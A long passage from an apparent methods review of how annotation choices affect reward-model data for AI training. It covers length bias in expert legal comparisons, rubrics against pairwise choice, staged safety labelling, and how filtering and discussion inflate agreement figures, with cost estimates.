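In 99.3% of the pairs, the response from the higher level was the longer one. Someone who always picked the longer response, regardless of content, would have far exceeded every lawyer's expected accuracy. Recovering the intended order therefore doesn't prove good judgement.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The researchers left the excellent response in each pair unchanged but replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the excellent response. The excellent responses' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

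The researchers estimate the role of length by assuming that it adds the same amount L when it favours the excellent response as it takes away when it doesn't:

- before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
- after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Here Q is the part of the advantage that does not depend on length. Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 0.133, which leaves Q = 0.070. Length accounts for about 66% of the original lead over 50%, and without the effect of length the excellent response would win about 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the lead that does not depend on length.

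A win rate of 57% isn't directly comparable with the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two are close. The 300 pairs were not a random sample, and longer responses may also earn more rubric points because they cover more items. The researchers didn't repeat the length test with rubrics. Some of L may not be bias. A longer legal analysis may deserve to win if the extra text covers important exceptions, and rewriting the weaker response to make it longer may have improved it in other ways.

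The speed of the lawyers' choices is also a reason for caution. In half of the pairs, one response was longer than the other by roughly 600 words or more. At the reading pace in de Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking study, the extra words alone would take over three minutes to read. Each response appeared in two of the three pairs, so lawyers didn't have to read it in full each time, but many probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut such as choosing the longer response may explain part of the time saved.

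### Were the rubrics a fair test?

The rubrics may have measured something other than the qualities the researchers varied. The experts wrote them for an existing set of tasks, before anyone had defined the three levels. One rubric had two criteria and another had 26. On about three-quarters of the criteria, two responses from different levels received the same points. A criterion that awards points for mentioning a filing deadline can't separate two memos that both mention it, even if one explains the consequences far better.

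The way the researchers checked their three levels may also have favoured pairwise choice. An experienced attorney reviewed the approach, and GPT-5.4 then compared responses in pairs, preferring excellent to good 69 times out of 100 and good to intermediate 67 times. This showed that a judge could tell the levels apart in pairs, but not that a judge using a rubric should be able to.

*JudgmentBench* gives little evidence on whether rubric scores or comparisons are more consistent. Because there were 50 versions of each response, lawyers rarely judged the same ones. They overlapped on 206 rubric scores, where agreement was moderate (0.442), but on only three comparisons. Lawyers' choices in comparisons matched the majority of their colleagues on the same task and pair of levels 66.2% of the time, but those colleagues had usually seen different versions.

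The result nevertheless fits the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 observation that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. Lawyers may also recognize a persuasive argument or a good strategy without being able to list its components in advance. A rubric leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. Even when graders score items separately, their overall impression can influence each score, which psychologists call the halo effect.

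### When criteria change during grading

Annotators may revise their criteria as they read, a problem known as criteria drift. Someone grading answers about wasps might not think about electrical wiring until the fortieth response recommends flooding the roof space. If they then start penalizing that advice, the first 39 scores follow a different standard from the later ones. Yang and colleagues cite *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar and colleagues (2024) among the work suggesting that a fixed list can fail when people disagree about the relevant qualities or can't easily state them beforehand.

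Drift suggests that a buyer can't write perfect criteria before seeing any responses. It is also expensive, because the buyer may have to discard labels made under the old criteria. Keeping the original list avoids that waste and keeps the labels consistent with each other, but none of them will account for the problem that the grader discovered.

A small pilot reduces the conflict. The buyer can draft the criteria, have annotators apply them to a varied sample, revise them, and then fix them before the main batch. Annotators then need to relabel the pilot sample under the final version. If they later find a serious omission, a record of which version was used for each label at least lets the buyer identify the labels to redo.

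Pairwise choices are partly protected against drift in an annotator's standards. An annotator who gradually becomes stricter about everything would lower both responses' scores by a similar amount and still choose the same one. But an annotator who starts to notice a new kind of fault could choose differently when only one response has it, and an overall label would not show why.

### Learning criteria from preferences

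Instead of choosing between criteria and preferences, a developer can use preferences to find out which criteria matter. Xu and colleagues do this for the weights of their checklist. They turn the answers about each image into a list of ones and zeros, subtract one image's list from the other's, and fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ( w₁ × difference₁ + w₂ × difference₂ + … )

In the wasp example, A gets a "yes" for explaining how to remove the nest and B gets one for avoiding danger. If 70% of people choose B, the weight on avoiding danger must be about 0.85 higher than the weight on explaining the removal. Both responses are on topic, so this pair can't help estimate the weight on being on topic. A developer needs many pairs to estimate all the weights, but perhaps not a huge number. On one set of image preferences, Xu and colleagues' model predicted 77.6% of people's choices after learning its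 weights from 200 pairs, 80.3% after 500 and 81.3% after 4,000, with no further gain at 8,000.

Those few hundred pairs were in addition to millions of checklist answers, which had already been used to train a model to answer the questions. Some weights were negative, which would suggest that a better answer to a question made people like an image less. The researchers attribute this to overlap between questions. They set the negative weights to zero and refitted the rest.

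Splitting preferences into a checklist didn't consistently make predictions more accurate. On the same public test, *VisionReward* predicted 81.7% of choices and HPSv2, which gives each image one overall score, predicted 83.3%. On the researchers' own test set, with ties excluded, *VisionReward* did better than HPSv2 on images (59.5% against 55.6%) and videos (72.1% against 62.5%). The checklist's clearer advantage is that a developer can see which questions decided the score.

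Learned weights can only change how much each criterion already on the list counts. Lv and colleagues used experts' choices between research reports to train a model that writes a new rubric for each question. With this method, the buyer doesn't have to foresee every criterion but has to pay for the preference labels first.

A rubric learned this way can also reproduce the annotators' biases. If the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* favoured long documents, a model trained on their choices might write criteria that reward thoroughness and coverage. Responses would still win for being long, even though the criteria looked reasonable. But a written criterion is easier to inspect and remove than a preference hidden inside a reward model.

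### What criteria cost and when they are worth it

A shared list of criteria costs little per label in a large project, because the buyer writes it only once. Applying the list can cost more, because it takes annotators time. Xu and colleagues' scheme judges each image or video on 18 to 20 sub-dimensions. If an annotator needed five seconds for each, judging two responses on 20 sub-dimensions would take over three minutes, compared with about two minutes for an ordinary preference judgement.

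A separate rubric for each prompt is expensive both to write and to apply. Yang and colleagues valued the time of the lawyers they recruited through a data company at $125 an hour. At that rate, the median rubric score costs $9.85 and the median pairwise choice $4.00. If an expert spends two hours writing a rubric and a colleague spends one hour reviewing it, the rubric adds $375. If the prompt has only one preference pair, the whole $375 goes toward labeling that pair, and the same money would pay for about 94 pairwise choices.

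At the median pace, scoring six responses to a prompt with a rubric takes about 28 minutes, and so does comparing all 15 pairs. With more than six responses, the rubric is faster unless the buyer compares only some of the pairs. A language model can also apply a finished rubric to thousands of responses during training, which spreads the cost of writing it. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Viswanathan and colleagues, which reports that models trained with checklists followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. This contrasts with the lawyers' results, but it is much easier to write a checklist for checking whether a response followed an instruction than for judging whether a legal argument is persuasive.

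Criteria are most useful when the buyer can state a requirement in advance, such as a word limit or a ban on dangerous advice, and check whether the response meets it. They are also necessary when a developer wants to enforce a minimum standard or find out why a response lost. For qualities such as persuasiveness, choosing the better response directly is probably cheaper and may be more accurate, as long as the buyer checks for length bias.

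Yang and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods by using rubrics to guide a comparison instead of producing a score. Lv and colleagues' instructions were already similar, since they included a ranked list of qualities. A buyer could test this approach by labelling 100 pairs with and without the written criteria and comparing both sets with trusted labels. At two minutes per judgement and $12 an hour, the 200 judgements would cost about $80 in wages, but 100 pairs would be enough to detect only a large difference in accuracy.

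## Does splitting the judgement into stages improve agreement?

After three projects split the judgement into steps, their labels matched a trusted standard more often. In one, crowdworkers' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. In the other two, labels from language models matched human labels about 9 to 12 percentage points more often. But each project also changed the criteria or gave annotators more information, so the steps may explain only part of the improvement.

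### Why the order of decisions might matter

In the wasps' nest example, an annotator who gives a single overall verdict must also decide whether the petrol in response A rules it out. If 60% think it does and choose B, while the rest choose A, two annotators agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

In staged annotation, annotators first say whether each response is safe, then rank the responses under a rule that safe ones always beat unsafe ones. Anyone who judges response A unsafe and response B safe therefore has to choose B. Written criteria could contain the same rule without stages. Staging also requires annotators to settle the safety question before weighing anything else, and it lets someone check the answer before others rely on it.

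Labelling each response for safety once also reduces the number of decisions. Nine responses need nine safety labels instead of a safety judgement in each of 36 pairs, and each response keeps the same label in every pair.

### How early mistakes carry forward

The second stage depends on the first, so a wrong safety label can spoil every comparison that involves the response. If the first label is right with probability q, the final label is right with probability

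accuracy = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀

where a₁ is the accuracy of the second stage after a right first label and a₀ is its accuracy after a wrong one. Suppose q is 90%, a₁ is 85% and a₀ is 30%. The final label is then right 79.5% of the time, which is better than an annotator who is right 75% of the time in a single pass. The advantage disappears if the first label is right less than about 82% of the time.

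Splitting the judgement into stages can raise agreement by more than it raises accuracy. In this example, single-pass annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs. Agreement rises to 67.4% if each annotator completes both stages independently, and to 72.9% if they all receive the same first-stage label. The shared label pushes all the annotators in the same direction, whether it is right or wrong, so they agree more often even though their final labels are no more accurate than with independent first stages. Applying the usual formula to 72.9% agreement would give an estimated accuracy of 84%, about four points too high.

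A project can reduce the effect of wrong first-stage labels by letting later annotators reject them. If they catch half of the wrong labels and never reject a right one, accuracy in the example rises to about 82%. However, annotators may be reluctant to question someone else's label.

### A project that changed from one stage to two

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a labelling project that began badly and improved after the researchers divided the task. The data paired questions written to provoke harmful responses with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The vendor AIJet Data supplied 70 full-time crowdworkers from a pool of about 200. Each of the 70 had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test.

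For the first two weeks, the crowdworkers judged whether each answer was safe and ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in a single stage. The researchers rejected every batch. They disagreed with the crowdworkers about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, especially whether a factual error makes an answer harmful and how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. They could not use much of the ranking data, because they considered a ranking meaningful only if the safety labels behind it were right.

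They blamed overly simple criteria and divided the work into two stages. In the first stage, annotators check a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, annotators see one question with several answers and their safety labels, and rank the answers once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness.

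Annotators who think a safety label is wrong can flag it and rank the answers according to their own view. The research team then re-evaluates the comparisons that involve the flagged answer.

Ji and colleagues report that splitting the judgement into two stages raised agreement during quality control by about 15%. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, and they call the two-stage method a significant factor. They also say that a series of yes-or-no questions helped annotators understand what the researchers wanted.

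### How much of the rise came from staging?

The original procedure already asked about safety before the rankings. The new one separated the two tasks and also replaced one broad safety question with 14 narrower ones. The improvement may therefore have come from the better criteria, which might have worked just as well in a single sitting.

The published guidelines also settle both original disputes. Misinformation makes an answer unsafe only when it concerns ethics, law or safety. An answer that describes the events of 6 January 2021 as a Ukrainian election is therefore wrong but safe, while one that approves of eating 4,000 milligrams of salt is unsafe. On controversial topics, neutral answers are safe and strongly opinionated ones are unsafe. If the researchers added these rules after the first fortnight, the rules alone would have removed some disagreements.

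Training and feedback changed too. AIJet passed on the annotators' questions to the researchers almost daily in April and May, and asked for several face-to-face meetings after the first rejections. The annotators were also gaining experience. The contract let the researchers reject any batch with less than 90% agreement, which gave the vendor a strong reason to learn what the researchers wanted. No group of annotators continued with the old method for comparison.

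The reported figures suggest that other changes also raised agreement. Agreement rose by about 25 percentage points from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second. Staging accounts for about three-fifths of that rise if the 15% attributed to it means percentage points, or about two-fifths (10 points) if it means 15% of the original rate.

All these rates measure agreement with the researchers, not accuracy. AIJet's inspectors reviewed every annotation before the researchers sampled at least 10% of each batch, so part of the rise may be due to better inspection rather than better labelling.

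### Agreement between crowdworkers

The larger of the two released datasets has an average of 3.34 safety annotations per answer, which show how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

| Stage | Judgement | Agreement between crowdworkers | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| Second | Which answer is more helpful | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| Second | Which answer is more harmless | 60.91% | 0.22 |

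The kappa for safety uses the reported share of unsafe labels, 55.36%. The other two kappas assume that annotators chose each side of a pair equally often. The crowdworkers agreed well on safety, but ranking the answers was still as hard as it is in many ordinary preference tasks. Without matching figures from the first two weeks, we can't tell from these rates whether staging helped the crowdworkers agree.

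The harmlessness figure may even overstate how often they agreed when they had a free choice. Two annotators who receive the same safety labels have to put a safe answer above an unsafe one. If m is the share of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and a is the agreement rate on the other pairs, then

overall agreement = m + (1 − m) × a

If the rule decided 10% of pairs, annotators agreed on only 57% of the rest. If it decided 22%, they agreed on 50% of the rest, no better than guessing. Since 45% of the labels are "safe", random pairing would produce one safe and one unsafe answer about half the time. If the rule decided that many pairs, agreement on the rest would have to be far below chance. So either answers to the same question usually had the same safety label, or different annotators often worked from different labels.

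The 14 questions could also bias the safety labels towards "unsafe". If an annotator wrongly reports a risk on 1% of the questions, and the errors are independent, about 13% of safe answers will be labelled "unsafe". Unsafe answers are less likely to be mislabelled, because the categories overlap. For example, an annotator who misses a risk under discrimination may still report it under hate speech.

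The rankings were useful for training despite the low agreement. Ji and colleagues trained a chatbot using a harm model that, like the one Dai and colleagues used, learns from both rankings and safety labels. GPT-4 chose it over the original Alpaca-7B on harmlessness 82.57% of the time. When they replaced the harm model with 14 classifiers, one for each category, the rate was 64.50% or 59.07%, depending on how they combined the classifiers' scores. The rankings seem to have added information that the categories lacked, although the two systems also differed in design.

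A second stage adds reading time if a different person does it. The questions averaged 14 words and the answers 61, so reading a question and three answers takes a little over a minute at the pace in de Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking study. At the crowdworkers' estimated pay of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, the extra reading costs 13 to 17 cents per question and yields three pairs of answers on each dimension.

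### Checking the answer before comparing the reasoning

A language model can label the same pairs by two methods without gaining experience or receiving feedback in between, which removes some of the problems with the crowdworker comparison. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *HRLAIF* with gpt-3.5-turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model at the time.

In the single-stage method, the model explains its reasoning and scores both responses, and the researchers average the scores from the two orders in which the responses are shown. The model often favoured detailed, well-presented responses over correct ones. On multiple-choice questions, its labels matched human judgements only 48.13% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers suggest that the model didn't always know the answer, and that it struggled to solve the problem, evaluate both responses and score them in a single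 step.

Their staged method for mathematics and multiple-choice questions has three steps:

1. The model checks each response's final answer against a reference answer.
2. Every right response beats every wrong one. Two wrong responses tie, and the reward model learns nothing from that pair.
3. The model compares the reasoning in the right responses, checking whether each step is correct.

The researchers collected nine responses per prompt. If five are right and four are wrong, the second step settles 20 of the 36 pairs and turns six into ties, leaving 10 for the model to compare.

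| Result | Starting model | Single-stage labels | Staged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, multiple choice | – | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Label accuracy, mathematics | – | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Label accuracy, all categories | – | 58.60% | 68.35% |
| Labelling cost per prompt | – | ¥0.32 | ¥0.35 |
| People's preference for the trained model over the starting model | – | 58.13% | 56.87% |
| Share of responses people found satisfactory | 62.92% | 58.33% | 65.00% |

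Human evaluators checked 500 pairs from each main category. Accuracy on open questions stayed at 78.05% and accuracy on the remaining tasks at 56.60%, because the researchers kept the single-stage method for both. The overall gain therefore depends on how much of the data is mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

The accuracy figures exclude ties, so the staged method isn't scored on pairs of wrong answers. This exclusion probably explains little of the improvement on multiple choice, because the single-stage labels there were already no better than guesses, and removing pairs on which the model was guessing would hardly change its accuracy.

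### The role of the reference answers

Li and colleagues compared only the two complete methods, and the single-stage prompt did not include the reference answer. Giving the model that answer may explain more of the gain than dividing the task does, so the separate effect of staging remains unknown. A fairer comparison would include the reference answer in both methods.

The results don't show that the third step works. Suppose again that five of nine responses are right. After removing the ties, two-thirds of the pairs contain one right response and one wrong one. A perfect check of the final answers would label all of these pairs correctly, and choosing at random would get half of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 83%. The staged method was slightly less accurate than this on both types of question. The actual share of right responses may be different, but accuracy in this range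 could come entirely from checking final answers.

Many public datasets include reference answers, but for private material someone has to write them. A wrong reference answer does the same kind of damage as a wrong safety label, because every response that matches it ranks above every response with the true answer. The method is also limited to questions with a checkable answer. Li and colleagues suggest generating tests for code, which would extend it to programming, but there is no obvious equivalent for the wedding-dress summaries. A current model could probably solve more of the problems without help, so the references would probably improve its labels less than they improved gpt-3.5-turbo's.

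### Preference and satisfaction after training

Li and colleagues trained one model on each set of labels and had an outside team of about 20 people evaluate the responses to 240 prompts. The reviewers chose between each trained model's response and the starting model's, and decided whether each response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful enough for the task. Three reviewers voted on each response, and another checked the results.

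People preferred the model trained on single-stage labels to the starting model, but found its responses satisfactory less often. Style was part of the reason. When a prompt asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the starting model and both trained models correctly answered $28.75. The trained models also explained the tip, so they won the preference comparison, even though the starting model's response was just as satisfactory. On other prompts, the extra detail introduced mistakes.

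The model trained on staged labels won slightly fewer preference comparisons than the one trained on single-stage labels, but more of its responses were satisfactory (156 against 140). The starting model gave 151 satisfactory responses, so the staged model's gain of five could easily be chance. The difference of 16 between the two trained models would be statistically significant only if the reviewers' verdicts on them differed for fewer than about 60 prompts.

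Only four of those 16 responses were to multiple-choice questions, and none were to mathematics problems. All three models had a 25% satisfaction rate on mathematics, even though the staged labels were much more accurate. One response was to a safety prompt and may reflect another change, since the researchers also added about 1,000 harmful prompts and paired the model's harmful responses with harmless rewrites.

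The other 11 came from categories such as summaries and classification, where the labelling method was the same for both models. The researchers believe better labels on some tasks may have prevented damage to others during training, but these small differences could also be due to chance.

Benchmark scores give some support to the researchers' view. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding had fallen from 47.26 to 39.42 with single-stage labels, but was 47.31 with the staged method. Longer training lowered both scores. When the researchers used the staged labels without the extra harmful prompts, the best average during training was 47.80, compared with 47.05 with single-stage labels. Staging therefore seems to have delayed the decline more than it raised the model's best score.

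### What staging added to the bill

The staged method increased the labelling cost by about 9%, from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per prompt (roughly five US cents either way). For all 18,500 prompts in the basic training set, the extra cost would be about ¥555. The answer check could have lowered the cost by leaving fewer pairs to compare, but longer instructions and explanations may have cancelled the saving. The price excludes the cost of writing any missing reference answers, and probably the cost of searching for harmful responses, since the researchers used GPT-4 for that.

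Li and colleagues compare this with human labels at ¥6.30 per pair, with three annotators each. They estimate that labelling the 36 pairs for one prompt would cost about ¥150, but 36 × ¥6.30 is ¥227. Human labelling would cost roughly 430 times as much as the staged method if the total is ¥150, and 650 times as much if it is ¥227.

Both ratios assume that people would compare all or most of the pairs separately. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank up to nine responses together, which requires less reading. People could also use the staged method. If the reference answers showed that only five responses were right, they would need to compare 10 pairs, which would cost ¥63.

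### Choosing criteria before scoring

The first stage can also set the criteria for judging the responses. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, this way. GPT-4 first read the prompt and listed up to five features of a good response, in order of importance. In a separate call, it scored each response from 1 to 5 according to how many of those features the response had.

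The researchers compared this with simple scoring in one stage, using a gold set of comparisons on which three human annotators had all agreed.

| Method | Agreement with the gold set, helpfulness | Agreement with the gold set, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one stage | 76.01% | 85.64% |
| GPT-4, two stages | 84.71% | 97.57% |
| Claude 3 Opus, two stages | 85.35% | 87.10% |

GPT-4's accuracy improved with staging by 8.7 points for helpfulness and 11.9 for harmlessness. But Claude's two-stage result for harmlessness was more than 10 points lower than GPT-4's, so the same procedure does not guarantee the same accuracy with another model. Without a one-stage result for Claude, we cannot tell whether staging helped it.

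The gold set is easier than ordinary data because it excludes every comparison that divided the annotators. Across the whole benchmark, annotators agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. If these are average rates between pairs of annotators, all three would agree on about 55% of helpfulness comparisons and 79% of harmlessness comparisons. On a random sample that included disputed comparisons, GPT-4's two-stage labels matched human labels only 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness.

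The annotators who labelled pairs also saw GPT-4's features, along with five more from Claude 3 Opus, and chose the five they considered most important. This probably made their judgements closer to GPT-4's. If the annotators who produced the gold set saw the features too, part of the apparent benefit of staging came from giving people and the model the same criteria.

The features may have helped because they were specific to each prompt. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a general list of qualities, such as accuracy, depth and creativity, to a one-stage prompt. Five of the six models they tested then picked the best of several responses less often, by up to eight percentage points. However, the right answers for this test came from GPT-4's two-stage scores, so it measured agreement with that method rather than with people.

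A mistake in the first stage affects all the responses to a prompt. If GPT-4 leaves danger out of its list of features for the wasps' nest question, the petrol response could receive full marks for its clear steps. A buyer could have someone review the lists before scoring begins, which takes much less reading than reviewing the responses.

Writing the features takes one extra call per prompt, which is a smaller proportional increase when each prompt has many responses. For helpfulness, the researchers used responses from 12 models, so each prompt needs 13 calls instead of 12. With only two responses, it would need three calls instead of two.

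### Rating turns before whole conversations

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also split the judgement into stages, for conversations that mix text and images. Annotators first rated each turn on four dimensions, such as text quality and whether the image matched the words. They then rated the whole conversation on five more, including its use of context and whether it covered the crucial steps. The preference label came from the combined scores.

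Agreement ranged from 80.6% to 86.3% across the nine dimensions. The average was slightly higher for the turn ratings (84.8%) than for the conversation ratings (82.2%). The researchers didn't compare these with ratings from a single stage, so we can't tell whether staging caused the high agreement.

Annotators also wrote reasons, criticisms and suggested improvements. With this written feedback, agreement was 1.7 to 4.6 points higher on the three dimensions with published results, although the paper's text reports a gain of 5 to 10 points. The gain came from adding written feedback to the ratings, not from the order of the ratings.

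Rating the parts first can draw attention away from problems that appear only in the whole. In an example from the guidelines, a chatbot teaching someone to draw a cat asks them to add colour before they have drawn the outline. The colouring instructions might be excellent on their own, but they come too early. Chen and colleagues found that conversations with high-scoring turns could still drift from what the user wanted and leave out important steps.

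Models trained on annotators' preferences about whole conversations also predicted their preferences about turns more easily than the reverse. Adding up the turn scores may therefore not give the right verdict on a conversation. A second stage needs its own questions, and annotators should be free to give a verdict that differs from the total.

### How to isolate the effect of order

An experiment could test whether question order affects agreement by randomly assigning annotators to two groups and giving both the same pairs, criteria and training. One group would answer the safety questions before choosing a response, and the other would answer them afterwards. Each annotator would complete both parts without seeing anyone else's labels, so shared first-stage labels couldn't raise the agreement rate.

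The experiment would need about 135 pairs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 65% to 80%. With two annotators per pair, the two groups would require 540 judgements, costing about $216 in wages at $12 an hour and two minutes per judgement. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% would take about 1,370 pairs per group and cost nearly $2,200. The safety questions and the trusted labels needed to check accuracy would cost extra.

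## Do review, discussion and filtering improve labels or only the agreement figure?

Revising the guidelines, discussing hard cases and collecting more labels can all improve a dataset. Discarding labels because they conflict raises agreement even when the labels contain no information. Projects often combine these operations and report a single agreement figure at the end, so a rise in that figure may be weak evidence that the labels improved.

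Pilot rounds can add information, because annotators learn from the revised guidelines what the question means. In a discussion, one annotator can point out a flaw that the other missed, and re-labelling a disputed item adds a new person's judgement. Discarding labels adds no information. It can still help if the discarded labels were worse than the rest, but disagreement alone doesn't show which label was wrong.

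### Agreement between coin tosses

Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two responses. For every pair, at least three of them will pick the same response, so a project that keeps only three matching labels per pair will report 100% agreement, even though those labels identify the better response only half the time.

Something similar happens with ratings. Suppose three annotators score each response from 0 to 4 at random. Their Krippendorff's alpha, using squared distances between scores, is 0, and on 48% of responses their scores are more than two points apart. The project's treatment of those responses determines the alpha it can report:

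| Treatment of the disputed responses | Alpha afterwards |
|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 0 |
| Add two random scores and keep all five | 0.08 |
| Discard them | 0.50 |
| Add two random scores and keep the closest three | 0.67 |

### Keeping the closest three of five

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a rule much like the last one in the table. About 1,000 annotators, hired through Scale AI, scored responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Three people scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. The project kept only the scores from the three annotators who agreed most.

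These annotators were clearly not guessing. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, so only about a fifth of responses needed the extra two, compared with 48% for random scores. Agreement also rose a great deal during the project:

| Quality | Kappa, initial collection | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, after final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | – |
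| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

The figures are Cohen's kappas, weighted so that a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. The first column covers early annotations. The second reflects several changes, including clearer guidelines from the researchers and the vendor, for example on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. The vendor also had people review every annotation at least twice and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. The second column also reflects keeping the closest three. For the third column, the researchers dropped prompts where the helpfulness scores for either response were still more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples.

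The final filter only selects data, and the changes in kappa are consistent with this. Kappa rose by about 0.08 on helpfulness and on correctness, two attributes that annotators scored almost identically, but by only about 0.01 on complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness.

The second column is harder to interpret. Agreement on verbosity rose by 0.19, and choosing the three closest helpfulness scores is very unlikely to have caused that. Clearer guidelines or better annotators probably explain the rise, unless the project chose the closest three based on all five qualities.

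There is some reason to think the project used a broader measure than helpfulness alone. Among any five scores from 0 to 4, at least three lie within two points of each other. If the project had chosen the closest three helpfulness scores for each response, the final filter should have found almost nothing to remove. Selection may therefore account for part of the rise on every quality, and the published figures can't separate its effect from that of clearer guidelines.

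The project excluded about half of all annotations, which roughly doubled the cost of each one it kept. Keeping three of an average 3.41 annotators per sample and dropping 10% of samples would remove only about 21% of annotations, so most of the exclusions probably came from the vendor's reviews and its removal of annotators.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model trained on the finished labels picked the better response 88.8% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 66.1% for the same model trained on the original HelpSteer data, which had one annotator per response. But Wang and colleagues also changed the prompts and used stronger models to write the responses, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from filtering.

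### Pilot rounds that change the question

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge answers to questions about images. Three experts decided whether each of two answers was correct and which was better. During the pilots, some experts objected to details that were impossible to verify from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors, but to count only major ones.

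Unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. For three people answering yes or no, this means average pairwise agreement rose from 74% to 83%. Annotators avoided disagreement about which answer was better 75% of the time, up from 63%.

The new guidelines probably made the labels more consistent, but they also changed what "correct" means, because an answer with a minor error now passes. This improves the labels if users don't care about minor errors and makes them less valid if they do. Some of the rise in agreement could also come from practice or easier items, unless both agreement rates were measured on the same items.

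*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on labels separate from its pilots. In the pilots, five professional annotators independently rated batches of 200 pairs of generated videos and discussed their conflicts after each batch, until agreement stopped changing. During the main work, Fleiss' kappa on a random sample of 1,000 pairs was 0.68, with a margin of error of 0.03. Because the annotators held their discussions on practice pairs, this figure measures how consistently they applied what they had learned.

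### Two annotators and one label

*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-editing project in which two experts examine a set of edited images together and discuss them until they agree on a ranking. To test this method, the researchers had four experts rank images alone and four pairs of experts rank the same images after discussion. "Consistency" in the table means that an edit left the rest of the image unchanged. "Convergence" is how often different experts, or different pairs, gave identical rankings.

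| Dimension | Convergence, single experts | Convergence, pairs | Match with majority, single experts | Match with majority, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.29% | 93.33% | 97.96% | 98.71% |
| Consistency | 82.88% | 95.00% | 96.41% | 99.55% |
| Overall quality | 79.06% | 90.32% | 95.25% | 97.09% |

Convergence on consistency rose by 12.12 percentage points. Luo and colleagues think one person can easily miss a slight distortion in the background, and discussion should catch this kind of error. If each expert independently notices a distortion 70% of the time, at least one member of a pair will notice it 91% of the time.

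Two partners who must agree have an agreement rate of 100%, whatever they decide. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing one pair with another. But a project that recorded both partners' final choices as separate votes would count one judgement twice. During discussion, a confident annotator can also talk a partner out of the right answer. Both labels are then wrong, and adding them to a majority vote makes the error harder to correct.

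The match with the majority is weaker evidence for the method. The majority vote pooled all the available rankings, including those of the pair or expert being tested. Even if three people vote by tossing coins, each matches the majority 75% of the time. Single experts also matched the majority in 95% to 98% of cases, so pairs gained at most about three points while using two people and more time per sample.

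A project can keep most of the benefit of discussion by having annotators label alone first and then discuss only the items they labeled differently. The first labels remain independent, so the project can report agreement on the same items before and after discussion.

### More labels for disputed items

Re-labelling directs extra work to the items that seem to need it. Suppose two annotators are each right on 84% of pairs, with independent errors. They disagree on 27% of pairs, and if a third annotator settles those, accuracy rises to 93%. Collecting three labels for every pair would be equally accurate, but this method needs only 2.27 labels per pair on average. It can't correct the 2.6% of pairs on which the first two annotators make the same mistake, because the third annotator sees only the disagreements.

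*WorldReasonBench* followed this approach for its ratings of generated videos. A video went to more annotators if its first two ratings differed by more than one point on any quality, or if it had three ratings and the gap was more than two points. Each disputed video received at least four ratings. The project kept the conflicting ratings, averaged them with the rest, and recorded a tie when two videos' weighted scores were less than 0.1 apart.

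Keeping every rating limits the inflation of the agreement figure but doesn't remove it. If two annotators give a video 1 and 5, their squared difference is 16. Two further ratings of 4 lower the average squared difference between pairs of annotators to 6, although the first two people still disagree as much as before. The project's alphas, between 0.65 and 0.72 for the separate qualities, were calculated after such ratings were added.

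### What discarding costs

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which each comparison has its own written criterion. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. The researchers removed 23% of the pairs because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus. This left 3,725 pairs (62%).

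The effect on cost depends on whether the researchers removed the bad criteria before or after annotators labelled the samples. If they removed them afterwards, each retained label cost 1/0.62, or 1.61 times its nominal price. If they removed them first, annotators labelled only 77% of the samples, and the factor falls to 0.77/0.62, or 1.24. At 40 cents per judgement and three judgements per pair, a usable pair would cost $1.94 with filtering after labelling and $1.49 with filtering before it, plus the cost of writing the criteria.

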